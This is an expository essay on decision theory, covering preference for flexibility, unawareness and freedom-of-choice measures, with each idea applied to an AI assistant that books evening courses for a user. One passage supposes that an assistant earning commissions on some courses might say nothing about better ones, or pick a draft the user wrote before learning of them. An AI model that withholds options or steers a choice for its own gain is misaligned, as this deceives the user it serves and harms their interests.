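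An assistant can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the user would pay €10 extra for the voucher in August, the assistant can ask how much extra they would pay once the autumn timetable is out. If the amount drops to zero, that suggests they were waiting for the timetable. The assistant can also repeat the question without a deadline, or ask whether the user would be just as happy if someone who knew their October tastes perfectly picked the course for them. A user who says no to that last question wants to choose for themselves, regardless of how sure they are about pottery.

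Answers to hypothetical questions may be unreliable, because people's stated preferences often weaken when they have to pay. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues (2015) in which 59% of participants chose to restrict their later options when this was free, but almost none did at a price of $0.25. The assistant would learn more from whether a user pays a small real charge, such as the difference in price between two vouchers.

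The menu experiments also involved very short delays. Participants in New York, in Rennes and on Mechanical Turk all valued their menus and chose from them in the same session. Someone who buys a voucher in August for a course in October has two months to change their mind, so their tastes may be much less certain than those of anyone in these experiments. They may also be worse at predicting their tastes, in which case what they would pay in August could be far too low or far too high.

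## Wants and options a person has not thought of

A user who buys a course voucher in August may find in October that they want a course they had never heard of. Kreps's 1979 theorem does not cover this case, because it derives a person's possible tastes from their choices but takes the list of options as given. A diner who has never heard of ramen can't say how much it would add to a menu's value, and a researcher can't ask about it without making the diner aware of it.

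### Circumstances missing from the list

Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, applied his earlier mathematics to people who know they can't predict everything that might happen. As Dekel and colleagues describe in their 1998 survey, such a person signs a contract that gives them a menu for each circumstance they can foresee. If they thought those circumstances covered everything that mattered, they could name a single option for each and lose nothing.

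Suppose the only circumstance a user can foresee is getting a job in Lisbon. They could tell an assistant to book Portuguese if they get the job and pottery if they don't. But they might pay extra to keep both courses open even if they get the job. That would show that, as they see it, getting the job doesn't settle what they will want. Kreps values a contract f by

V(f) = Σₛ Σₕ max U(x, h, s), with the maximum taken over the options x in f(s)

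Here f(s) is the menu for the foreseen circumstance s, and each h is one way of filling in what s leaves out. The user doesn't have to say what else could happen once they have the job. The theorem derives the h's from the user's ranking of contracts, just as the 1979 theorem derived tastes from a ranking of menus.

A later paper, *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*, questions whether Kreps's approach captures anything unforeseen. If people behave as if they had considered every payoff they might get, it asks, "do we really have unforeseen contingencies?"

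A diner can rank three dishes in only 13 ways, counting ties. A new diet, a toothache or a waiter's recommendation can change what the diner wants, but the result is always one of those 13 rankings. A diner who has considered all 13 is therefore prepared for any change in what they want, even if they can't name any event that would cause one.

This argument works only if the list of dishes is complete. A fourth dish raises the number of rankings to 75, and a diner who has never heard of that dish can't consider most of them. Kreps's second interpretation therefore allows for unforeseen events but not for unforeseen options.

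A preference for flexibility is also poor evidence that a person suspects there are options they have not thought of. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, proves that every ranking of menus that satisfies Kreps's axioms fits a model of a person who is aware of every option and uncertain only about which they will prefer.

### Later tastes that match none of the inferred ones

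Even when the list of options is complete, the person may never have the tastes in Kreps's formula. Theorists interpret these tastes as possible future rankings, but Sagi (2006), in *What is an 'endogenous state space'?*, objects that the person's actual later ranking need not match any of them.

Two lists of tastes, one with ties and one without, fit the choices of the diner who always prefers the longer menu. Neither list includes the ranking of steak first, fish second and chicken last, but the diner may still rank the dishes that way at dinner. This is consistent with Kreps's axioms, which apply only to the choice of restaurant.

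A theorist could add an assumption that the later ranking must be one of those in the formula. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, reject this because they think an axiom should restrict what people do, not the mathematics that describes it. They require instead that people don't later choose something they were willing to give up earlier. If the diner would have paid to keep each of the three dishes on the menu, ordering any of them is consistent. If the diner saw no value in adding chicken to a menu of steak and fish, they shouldn't order chicken when all three are available.

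Sagi (2006) likewise defines a subjective state in terms of the person's preferences, not as a future ranking. Ahn and Sarver partly answer the objection by giving conditions on later choices under which the inferred tastes match the actual ones. Until an assistant has seen enough choices to check those conditions, it should treat a list of inferred tastes as a summary of what the user chose in August. If the user wants something in October that fits none of those tastes, the list may be wrong, and the user may not be confused.

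### Unawareness is not zero probability

Dekel and colleagues' survey gives a reason not to model an unforeseen possibility as one with a probability of zero. An important advantage of a short contract over a long one is that the near future is easier to foresee. But a firm that gave zero probability to everything it hadn't thought of would see no drawback to leaving those things out of a twenty-year contract, so the short contract would lose this advantage.

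The survey also points out that people can be unaware of things they are able to imagine, because they may not think of them in time. Not every gap in awareness matters. Someone choosing a route to work doesn't need to consider every possible roadworks site or ambulance if they have a good estimate of how long each route takes. Similarly, an assistant doesn't need a complete account of why users drop out of evening courses if it knows how often they do.

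### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe knowledge with a *state space*. Each state is a complete description of one way the world might be, not just a possible taste. A person knows something if it is true in every state they consider possible.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model can describe someone who has failed to think of something. They use an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. They impose three conditions:

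- **Plausibility.** If Hart is unaware of the regulation, he doesn't know that it applies, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.
- **KU introspection.** Hart never knows that he is unaware of this particular regulation. He may know that he has overlooked something, but not that it is this.
- **AU introspection.** If Hart is unaware of the regulation, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

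Together, these conditions conflict with the standard model, though each sounds harmless. Suppose Hart is unaware of the regulation. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of his unawareness. Plausibility then implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know about his unawareness. But by KU introspection, he never knows about it, so "Hart doesn't know that he is unaware of the regulation" is true in every state. Hart therefore fails to know something that is true in every state.

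The standard model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, so Hart can't be unaware of the regulation. If we drop that assumption but still require people to know whatever follows from what they know, another problem arises. A statement that is true in every state follows from any other statement, so if Hart doesn't know it, he can't know anything.

The same problem arises under a much weaker assumption, that someone who is aware of a regulation knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it applies, it applies". In a standard state space, every trivial truth holds in every state, so these truths are indistinguishable in the model. Hart does not know one of them, so he knows none of them and must be unaware of everything.

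Before this result, several theorists had hoped to describe unawareness by relaxing a single assumption, that people who don't know something know that they don't. Dekel and colleagues test the idea on a story about Sherlock Holmes. A human intruder would have made the dog bark, and a canine one would have made the cat howl. On a quiet night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson draws no conclusion, and seems unaware that the dog might have barked at a human. But in this model, Watson is unaware of a human intruder exactly when the night is quiet, so the two are the same event. Since he is aware of quiet nights, he must also be aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

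The problem arises because a standard model uses the same set of states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own. If Hart has never thought of the regulation, the possibilities he considers shouldn't specify whether it applies, but every state in the model does.

Later models separate the two kinds of description. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed a generalized state-space model in which several people can be unaware of different things. Piermont explains that their approach uses many state spaces, some more expressive than others. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that the 1998 theorem establishes its claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces may be inadequate for one of them, but that there is no reason to think so for the other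 two.

Whichever side is right about the theorem, an assistant needs to keep its own list of courses separate from the user's. A user who has never heard of a course on book restoration hasn't decided against it, so the assistant shouldn't assign zero probability to the user wanting it.

### Hal's phone

Hart can know that he has probably overlooked something without knowing what. Piermont calls this *introspective unawareness*, and asks how it would affect someone's choices.

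In his example, Hal's mother, Avril, will buy him a new smartphone in six months, when three models, x, y and z, will be on sale, but Hal has to give her instructions today. If he has heard of all three phones and is unsure only about their prices and features, he can write a *contingent plan*, which says what to buy in each circumstance. For example, he can tell Avril to buy x if it costs less than €300 and y otherwise.

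Suppose Hal has never heard of z. If he is *naively* unaware, it doesn't occur to him that he might have missed a phone, and he will write the same plan. If he is *introspectively* unaware, he knows that something better than x and y may turn up, but he can't tell Avril to buy it because he doesn't know what it is. He would rather wait, even if he could write a plan of any length.

Piermont turns this into a precise test. A plan is a finite list of statements, each paired with an option. When it is time to choose, the person will know exactly one of the statements to be true. The plan is *acceptable* if the person knows today that, whatever they learn, the option paired with that statement will be available and they won't know of a better one.

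An acceptable plan can sometimes miss the best option. Suppose a user will learn by October whether they have the job in Lisbon. With the job, Portuguese will be best. Without it, Portuguese will be worst and either pottery or statistics will be best, but they won't know which by October. "Portuguese if I get the job, otherwise pottery" is acceptable, because waiting wouldn't help them choose between pottery and statistics. "Pottery either way" isn't acceptable, because if they get the job they will know that Portuguese is better.

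Piermont proves two theorems about such plans, both for models with finitely many states:

- If a person is aware of every option in every state, they have an acceptable plan. There are only finitely many things they could learn, so they can list them all and name an option they would be willing to choose in each case.
- If a person finds every plan unacceptable, they know that there may be an option they are unaware of. Otherwise they would be sure that they knew all the options, and the reasoning behind the first theorem would give them an acceptable plan.

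So a person who would pay to delay, when they could commit to any plan they liked, must be introspectively unaware. No uncertainty, however complicated, can explain this behaviour. Dekel and colleagues noted in a 1998 survey that Daniel Ellsberg's examples had shown plausible behaviour under unknown probabilities that the standard theory couldn't explain, but that nobody had found a similar thought experiment for unforeseen contingencies. Hal's refusal to commit comes fairly close to being one.

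Hal's refusal shows only that Hal suspects a gap, which may not exist. In another of Piermont's examples, a person who is aware of every option but can't rule out more also refuses every plan. Acceptability is also a very strict standard, because even the smallest possibility of a better phone makes every plan unacceptable. Whether the difference matters depends on how much Hal would pay to wait.

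### Asking without giving the answer away

A researcher measuring how much Hal would pay can't offer him every possible plan, because mentioning phone z would reveal it to him. In Piermont's method, Hal writes his own plan and states the smallest payment for which he would commit to it. The researcher then draws a random amount. If it is lower than Hal's figure, he gets no payment and chooses freely in six months. If it is at least as high, he receives the amount drawn and Avril follows his plan.

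Hal does best by answering honestly. Suppose commitment is worth €20 less to him than waiting. If he asks for €30 and the draw is €25, he misses a payment that would have more than compensated him. If he asks for €10 and the draw is €15, he has to commit for €15, which is €5 too little. He also has reason to submit his best plan, because he needs less compensation for a better one. If he has an acceptable plan, he can ask for nothing. The researcher mentions only phones that Hal has mentioned, and doesn't need to have heard of z.

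People may also ask for money for reasons outside the model. Hal's plan might tell Avril to buy y if he has grown tired of large phones, and she may have no way of checking whether he has. Piermont acknowledges that people who can't prove what they know may prefer to delay even if they are fully aware. Ergin and Sarver's diner, who dislikes thinking through cases that may never arise, would want compensation for writing the plan. Someone who enjoys choosing would want compensation for giving up the choice. A positive figure is therefore weak evidence of unawareness unless the researcher can exclude these motives. A figure of zero doesn't show that Hal is aware of everything either, because he would give the same answer if he were naively unaware.

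### What a plan can do for a user

If a user is unsure only how much they will like the courses they know of, an assistant can serve them by following an acceptable plan written today, provided it can tell which circumstance has arisen. Piermont shows that, for people who are aware of every option and will know their ranking when the time comes, a menu of only the options named in an acceptable plan does as well as the whole list. So if the plan names only Portuguese and pottery, a voucher for those two courses is enough.

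A plan can't do this for an introspectively unaware user, however many cases it covers, because it doesn't include the course they are worried about missing. For the same reason, a voucher limited to courses the user has named doesn't help. They need a voucher that also covers courses they haven't named, and they need to choose later, when they may have heard of more courses.

If the assistant knows of such courses, it can tell the user about them. But hearing about one new option may make a person suspect there are many others. In Piermont's second story, Avril wants to hire Hal to write a program over the summer, but Hal could develop his own app instead. The best programming language for the job depends on which of two equally likely states occurs. Hal knows C++ and Java, but in the second state Haskell, a language he hasn't heard of, would be better for both him and Avril. If Avril mentions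 Haskell, Hal will realize how little he knows about programming and start to think his own app could be worth much more.

Piermont works through a numerical example of this kind, in which Hal initially values his alternative at 3 in the first state and 4 in the second. After hearing of the new language, he values it at 6 and 5. These are three contracts Avril could offer:

| Contract | Hal gets (state 1, state 2) | Avril gets (state 1, state 2) | Avril's average |
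|---|---|---|---|
| Known languages only; Avril pays 1 in state 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| New language in state 2; no payment | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| New language in state 2; Avril pays 3 in state 1 | 6, 5 | 1, 4 | 2.5 |

The second contract is at least as good as the first for both of them in each state, and strictly better in state 2. But Hal would refuse it, because reading it would raise the value he puts on his alternative in state 1 to 6. To get him to accept the new language, Avril would have to offer the third contract, which is worse for her than the first. So she offers the first and does not mention the new language.

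She can do better by fixing the language for state 1 and leaving state 2 open. If state 2 occurs, she can propose the new language then, and Hal will accept because it gives him the 5 he now expects from his alternative. Piermont notes that a gap in the contract might itself make Hal suspicious but leaves that problem for later work.

An assistant that earns a commission on certain courses would have the same reason as Avril to keep quiet about others. Piermont (2023), in *Eliciting Awareness*, studies how a decision maker can get a more aware expert to reveal everything relevant. He proves that any scheme that achieves this is equivalent to a game played in rounds. In each round, the decision maker proposes a plan and the expert may reveal possibilities the decision maker hadn't thought of. When the expert has nothing new to reveal, they choose which of the proposed plans to carry out.

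The expert can't lose by revealing more, because all the earlier plans remain available. To choose a course, the user would draft instructions, the assistant would point out a course they had missed, and the user would draft new ones. To get full disclosure, the user has to let the assistant make the final choice among the drafts. If its commission influences that choice, the assistant may pick an early draft that the user wrote before learning about the better courses.

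### Giving the unknown a probability and a utility

Piermont's method measures how much someone would pay to avoid committing, but not how likely they think a surprise is or whether they expect a pleasant one. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, developed a theory that separates these two beliefs. It covers unforeseen results of known actions, but they left the discovery of new actions for later work. In the voucher example, the theory covers an unexpected result of taking pottery, but not a course the user has never heard of.

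Karni and Vierø give the example of a choice between two medicines for the same condition. Each medicine can succeed or fail, and each might also have a result that nobody has thought of, which they represent by the catch-all outcome "none of the above". A state assigns one of these three outcomes to each medicine, so there are nine states, four of which involve no surprises. Karni and Vierø prove that a person who satisfies their axioms gives each state a probability and each outcome, including the catch-all, a utility.

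Suppose success is worth 10 to a patient and failure 0. The old medicine has a 0.6 chance of success, and after years of use the patient is sure it has no unknown effects. The new one has a 0.7 chance of success, a 0.2 chance of failure and a 0.1 chance of something unforeseen. If u is the utility of the unforeseen result, the old medicine is worth 6 and the new one is worth 7 + 0.1u, so the patient should take the new medicine if u is greater than −10. A patient who is indifferent between an unforeseen result and failure (u = 0) will take it, while one for whom u = −15 will stay with the old medicine.

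A researcher can infer both numbers from the patient's choices. To find the probability, the researcher can have the patient choose between a prize they get if something unforeseen happens and a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. If the patient is indifferent when the lottery's chance is 0.1, the patient's probability that something unforeseen will happen is 0.1.

The utility is harder to measure, because nobody can hand over an outcome they can't describe. Karni and Vierø instead use a promise to deliver the new outcome, whatever it is, that applies only if one turns up. Suppose that in this event the patient is indifferent between failure and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.4 chance of the new outcome. With utilities of 10 for success, 0 for failure and u for the new outcome, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4u = 0, so u = −15.

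These figures describe the patient's attitude, not the medicine. One patient could give the unforeseen result a probability of 0.001 and another could give it 0.5, and both could satisfy every axiom. The theory gives no reason to prefer either figure. It also gives the same utility to every unforeseen result, whether it turns out to be a mild rash or a stroke.

Asking a patient to bet on something they haven't thought of could also put the idea in their head. Karni and Vierø therefore describe choices that would reveal awareness of unawareness without mentioning the possibility of unknown outcomes. Suppose a patient would rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's, but chooses to take the old one. That would be inconsistent if success and failure were the only outcomes they had in mind, so they must be worried about something else.

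However, that something may be familiar to the person. For example, the patient may dislike the taste of the new medicine, and the researcher may have left taste off the list of outcomes. Piermont objects that models of this kind require the modeller to know in advance exactly what the person is aware of. His method avoids this by using only the options that the person mentions.

### When the unknown becomes known

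Suppose the patient learns that the new medicine can cause vivid dreams. An ordinary Bayesian learns by ruling out possibilities and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, but here the patient has to add a possibility. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, the patient may have to scale down the probabilities of success and failure to make room for it, but keeps the ratio between them the same.

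The discovery can also change how much the patient thinks remains unknown. Explorers who mapped a new region of the Earth left fewer regions to discover, while the structure of DNA raised many questions that nobody had thought to ask. The following probabilities for the new medicine all satisfy the rule:

| | Success | Failure | Vivid dreams | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.70 | 0.20 | – | 0.10 |
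| After, if less seems unknown | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| After, if as much seems unknown | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| After, if more seems unknown | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Success is 3.5 times as likely as failure in every row. The rule determines only this ratio, so the patient still has to decide how likely the dreams are and how much remains unknown.

Even the fixed ratio depends on the assumption that discovering a new outcome doesn't change how the patient compares the old ones. This is reasonable if the dreams are only an extra effect, but not if they make people stop taking the medicine, because failure then becomes more likely relative to success. Tastes can shift in the same way. A user who discovers a course on restoring old ceramics may realize that they liked pottery for its history, and lose interest in the pottery course but not in statistics.

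To use these numbers, an assistant would need better grounds for them than the user's guess. It could look at how often earlier users took a course they hadn't known about in August, and how much they preferred it to their original choice. Karni and Vierø mention a related problem in statistics, in which a biologist who keeps sampling animals may find a species nobody suspected. A long record of samples gives the biologist some idea of how often to expect one.

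Such a record is most useful for courses that the assistant knows about and the user doesn't, but the assistant could simply show the user those courses in the catalogue. For courses that nobody has designed yet, the assistant has to assume that future surprises will be about as common and as welcome as past ones. It could include a number based on that assumption in its calculation, but the number would be only as reliable as the assumption.

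## Ranking menus by freedom, without forecasting tastes

An assistant that can't forecast what its user will want might try to compare menus by how much freedom of choice each one offers, as theorists of freedom have done since the 1980s. A voucher for any one of five courses may then be better than a voucher for any one of four, even if nobody can say which course the user will take. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, found that only one ranking satisfies three plausible axioms. That ranking counts the options in each menu, and they called it a "naive principle" themselves.

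### From three axioms to a count

In this literature, A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ∼ B that the two offer the same amount. The comparisons are transitive, and the axioms are:

- **No choice.** {x} ∼ {y} for any two options. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- **Some choice.** {x, y} ≻ {x}. A second option always adds freedom.
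- **Independence.** If x is on neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

These axioms lead to counting. They imply, for example, that {pottery, statistics} and {Portuguese, drawing} offer equal freedom. By the first axiom, {pottery} ∼ {Portuguese}, and adding statistics to both gives {pottery, statistics} ∼ {Portuguese, statistics}. Similarly, {statistics} ∼ {drawing}, and adding Portuguese to both gives {Portuguese, statistics} ∼ {Portuguese, drawing}. Swapping one course at a time like this turns any menu into any other of the same length, so all menus of the same length offer equal freedom.

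By the second axiom, {pottery, statistics} ≻ {pottery}. Independence lets us add the same courses to both sides, so adding a course to a menu of any length increases its freedom. To compare a menu of five courses with a menu of three, we can remove two courses from the longer one. Each removal reduces its freedom, and the remaining three courses tie with the shorter menu, so the five-course menu offers more freedom.

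Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one matters most. If they require only that a second option not make a menu worse, they allow one more ranking, in which all menus tie. If we also drop half of the independence axiom, so that adding an option to both menus preserves their ranking but removing one need not, a ranking can also count options up to some limit, such as three, and ignore the rest. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, so Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the main source of the result.

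### Duplicates and options nobody wants

In a standard example, one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car. Neither has a choice, so by the first axiom they are equally free. Suppose both can now also use a red car. By independence they are still equally free, even though the first traveller has gained a different way to travel and the second only a different colour of car.

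The count also depends on how finely someone divides the list. A college can turn one pottery course into ten options by offering ten start times. AI objectives that count the goals a person can reach have a similar problem.

Barberà and colleagues report that Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom itself. In his example, he can get home only by walking normally in one case, and only by hopping on one leg in the other. The axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases, which he considered absurd because he would much rather walk. Letting him hop when he can already walk also doesn't seem to give him more freedom, which counts against the second axiom. Sen concluded that effective freedom "cannot be disassociated from our preferences".

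A defender of counting could reply, using a distinction drawn by the philosopher Martin van Hees, that the amount of freedom a menu offers is different from the value of that freedom. On that view, Sen has equally little freedom in both cases, but it is worth less to him when he has to hop. This reply preserves the axiom, but then the count doesn't tell us which menu to give someone.

### Counting only some of the options

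Peter Jones and Robert Sugden used the no-choice axiom in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu later rediscovered it independently. To deal with options like hopping, Jones and Sugden asked which preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. An option is *significant* on a menu if at least one of those preferences ranks it strictly above everything else there. Two principles then seem natural: adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

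Jones and Sugden proved that these principles conflict with the no-choice axiom whenever every reasonable person would prefer one option to another. If everyone would rather walk than hop, adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Adding hopping to {walk} does not, so {walk, hop} ∼ {walk}. It follows that {walk} ≻ {hop}, but the two menus tie under the no-choice axiom.

Which principle to give up depends on why freedom matters. Sugden later argued that if choosing is valuable because it develops a person's faculties, as Mill thought, adding even a significant option can reduce the value of a menu. Someone who has to think hard about three careers may stop thinking when a fourth appears that is obviously better than the others. If freedom is valuable because it lets people get what they want, the fourth career is a clear gain and the no-choice axiom must be given up.

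In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting only the options that are best on the menu under at least one reasonable preference. For example, a craft voucher covers pottery on Mondays, the same pottery course on Tuesdays, and a Tuesday course on a repealed tax law. A mixed voucher covers statistics on Mondays and Portuguese on Tuesdays. Suppose every reasonable person ranks the tax course last, while each of the other four courses is some reasonable person's favourite. If all options count, the craft voucher wins by three to two. Pattanaik and Xu's rule excludes the tax course, so the vouchers tie at two.

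Clemens Puppe proposed in 1996 inferring which options matter to a person from how they rank menus by freedom. An option is *essential* on a menu if removing it reduces the menu's freedom. The tax course is essential for someone who counts every course, but not for someone who counts only reasonable choices. Puppe required every menu to have at least one essential option.

Kreps's theorem connects rankings of menus by freedom to tastes, even when the rankings seem to assume nothing about them. Puppe and Klaus Nehring showed that if such a ranking satisfies Kreps's two axioms, there is a list of preferences that explains which additions to a menu are worthless.

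Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, compare two menus by combining them and counting how many essential options in the combined menu come from each. This can produce a cycle, as in this version of their example:

- Three pottery classes, each on a fixed evening, beat {statistics, Portuguese} by three to two.
- {statistics, Portuguese} beats a pottery course that students can attend on any evening by two to one.
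- The any-evening course beats the three fixed classes by one to nil, because nobody would choose a fixed class when the flexible one is available.

Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if a single ranking of options, possibly with ties, determines what is essential on every menu. The 1998 count can't produce a cycle, because it scores each menu separately. But it ranks the three fixed classes above the any-evening course, although everyone would prefer that course to any of the three.

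### Measuring how different the options are

None of these counts considers how alike the options are. In their 2002 theory of diversity, Nehring and Puppe start from the features of the options. Each feature has a weight, and a menu's diversity is the total weight of the features it covers:

D(A) = Σ λ(f), summed over every feature f that at least one option in A has

An option adds nothing to a menu's score if the menu already has all its features. Suppose the weights are 4 each for pottery, statistics and Portuguese, 1 each for Monday and Tuesday, and 0 for repealed tax law. The craft voucher scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, because the second pottery course adds only another evening. The mixed voucher scores 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10.

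| Rule | Craft voucher | Mixed voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Count every course | 3 | 2 |
| Count only courses that are best under some reasonable preference | 2 | 2 |
| Add up the weights of the features | 6 | 10 |

The last result depends on the weights. If pottery has a weight of 10, the craft voucher wins 12 to 10. If repealed tax law has a weight of 4, the vouchers tie.

The diversity formula is also a special case of Kreps's formula, in which each feature is a possible taste that any option with that feature satisfies completely and no other option satisfies at all. The tastes in Kreps's proof are all-or-nothing in the same way. So an analyst who thinks only about variety and one who thinks about uncertain wants can end up doing the same calculation, though they would justify the weights differently.

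### Arrow and Sen on what freedom is for

If a measure of freedom needs a list of possible preferences anyway, it can also assign each one a probability, as Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995. Foster reports that Arrow thought freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences" and that a usable measure must compare any two menus. He therefore valued a menu by its expected utility to someone who will learn their preference before choosing. This is Kreps's formula with the probabilities written out, but Arrow used it to measure freedom.

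Foster's example is a film fan, Kamala, who wants dancing on some nights and fighting on others. Suppose both moods are equally likely. These are the values of three films:

| | Dance mood | Fight mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance film | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Fight film | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed film | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any one film alone is worth 0. The dance and fight films together are worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4, because Kamala can match the film to her mood. The mixed film adds no value to that pair, because one of the other two films is always better.

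It matters whether Kamala picks a film before or after she knows her mood. If she has to pick before, the mixed film guarantees her 0, while the others could leave her with −3 or −5. Sen used a similar example to show that a cautious person might value the mixed film in that case.

Arrow's formula can also reproduce Pattanaik and Xu's count. Suppose a person is equally likely to have any of the six strict rankings of three courses, and the first, second and third choices are worth 3, 2 and 1. Every menu of one course is then worth 2, every menu of two is worth about 2.67, and the menu of all three is worth 3. Foster proves a general result of this kind. Counting courses therefore ranks menus as if every taste were equally likely, and anyone using the count to predict what a user will need should ask whether that is plausible.

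Sen agreed with Arrow that preferences matter, but he also thought freedom has value in itself. In his 1987 lecture *Freedom of Choice*, he separated this intrinsic value from freedom's instrumental role. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. If she is certain of that, Arrow's formula gives no value to her other possible careers. On Sen's view, she has more freedom if she picks engineering from a wide range of good careers than if engineering is the only career open to her.

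Sen also cared about the process that leads to a choice. Suppose Jill becomes a teacher because her society has closed engineering to women, because a village chief pressed her to teach, or because an official decided for her. Even if she would have become a teacher anyway, something has gone wrong that her final job doesn't show. Her menu may not show it either. Barberà and colleagues note that a football career can be missing from someone's menu because the state bars Black players or because of a physical handicap. The menu is the same in both cases, but the ban arguably takes away more freedom.

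Arrow returned to the subject in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), pointing out difficulties in existing attempts to formalize freedom and mildly supporting his own interpretation. Ferreira and colleagues' survey gives some evidence that many people share Sen's view, since a preference for flexibility didn't explain participants' answers, but a survey can't show that the view is right. Arrow and Sen would both keep many careers open for a graduate who hasn't made up her mind. They disagree most about good careers that she is certain not to choose.

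### Opportunity without coherent preferences

Arrow's formula assumes that the person will turn out to have one of several coherent preferences. Experiments in behavioural economics cast doubt on this, because people's choices often depend on how the options are presented. Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, therefore proposed a standard for economic policy that doesn't need coherent preferences. Under this standard, people should be able to get what they want when they choose, even if it is inconsistent with what they wanted before.

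*Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) gives a formal version of the criterion for an economy in which people trade. An arrangement meets it if everyone's choices are possible together, and if any feasible outcome it rules out would leave at least one person with the same goods as an option they already have, but less money.

Suppose Ann has a place on a pottery course and Ben has €50. If the college bans resale, Ben can't buy the place for €30, although both might want that, so the ban fails the test. Now suppose the college allows resale at €30, and Ann chooses to sell exactly when Ben chooses to buy. A sale at €40 is still impossible, but Ben has no reason to want one when he can pay €30, and Ann has no reason to want one at €20. The arrangement passes, and we didn't need to know why either of them wants the place or whether they would make the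 same choice next week. We assumed only that each prefers more money to less.

This approach suits wants that have not yet formed, because nobody has to list them or estimate how likely they are. *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden's reply to the economist Christian Schubert, describes a person who regards future preferences as their own, even without knowing what they will be. Such a person may deliberate or cultivate new tastes before choosing. Accepting the result is only "a delegation of future decisions to itself in the future". So when the user who booked statistics in August asks for pottery in October, the October request counts.

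Schubert objects that people sometimes want to restrict their own later choices. Sugden accepts that some do, for instance to resist addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for such cases, but he thinks they are exceptional. He also points out that a market that sells people ways to bind themselves will tend to sell them ways to escape those restrictions.

Schubert proposes instead to value opportunities to try out new preferences. Sugden replies that most people doing their weekly shopping would rather have a well-stocked supermarket than a small shop full of things they have never tried. His reply is persuasive for groceries, because most shoppers already know roughly what they want, but less persuasive for someone choosing a first evening course, who may need to try several subjects before wanting any of them.

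Sugden's criterion also can't rank the craft voucher against the mixed voucher. It supports adding options to a menu, but neither voucher includes all of the other's options, so someone who has to buy one of them needs another way to compare them. Sugden doesn't try to measure the size of people's menus, because in an economy one person can often take an option only if other people make suitable choices.

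### Whose wants count

Counting options compares menus without any knowledge of tastes, but it favours the craft voucher, which has two nearly identical courses and a third that no reasonable person would choose. Avoiding that result requires a judgement about what people might want. Jones and Sugden need to know which preferences are reasonable, Nehring and Puppe need weights for the features, and Arrow needs probabilities. Puppe can leave the judgement to the person whose freedom is at stake, but only if that person can already rank menus by freedom.

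The rankings given by one of Foster's measures depend heavily on this judgement. The measure takes a list of possible preferences and counts the options that a menu *effectively* includes. A menu effectively includes an option if, under each preference on the list, something on the menu is at least as good. The mixed voucher effectively includes the tax course, because statistics or Portuguese is better under every preference on the list. The two vouchers therefore tie at three. If the list contains every possible preference, a menu effectively includes only what is actually on it, and the measure becomes Pattanaik and Xu's count. If the list contains a single preference, the measure ranks menus by their best option, as in the benchmark of the diner who knows what they want.

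Whoever writes the list of reasonable preferences has to decide how unusual a want can be before they leave it out. A user who takes up the history of taxation in October may want the course on the repealed law more than any other. A list drawn up in August could easily omit that taste, and the measure would then give the course no value. Including every conceivable taste would protect this user, but then a college could make any voucher look better by adding courses that hardly anyone wants.

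## A decision rule for an assistant that must act or wait

Kreps's formula values menus, but an assistant has to choose between actions. It can use the formula if it values each action by the menu that the action leaves the user. Write M(a) for the menu left by action a, c(a) for the action's cost, and p(s) for the probability that the user will turn out to have taste s:

value of a = Σₛ p(s) max U(x, s) − c(a), with the maximum taken over the options x in M(a)

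The assistant takes the action with the highest value. The cost covers money, delay and the user's effort, measured on the same scale as U. Kreps's theorem starts from a complete ranking of menus and derives tastes from it. Under this rule, the assistant has to estimate the probabilities and utilities first, then derive a ranking from them.

### Enrolling now or buying the voucher

Suppose the user will want course A with probability 0.9 and course B with probability 0.1. The course they want is worth 1 to them and the other is worth nothing. Enrolling them in A leaves the menu {A}, which has an expected value of 0.9. Buying a voucher for either course leaves {A, B}, which is worth 1 minus the voucher's extra cost, c. The assistant should buy the voucher if c is below 0.1. If getting the right course is worth €200 to the user, the assistant should pay up to €20 more for the voucher.

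The limit depends on the strength of the less likely want as well as its probability. If B would be worth 5 to a user who wanted it, the voucher would be worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the assistant should pay up to 0.5 extra for it.

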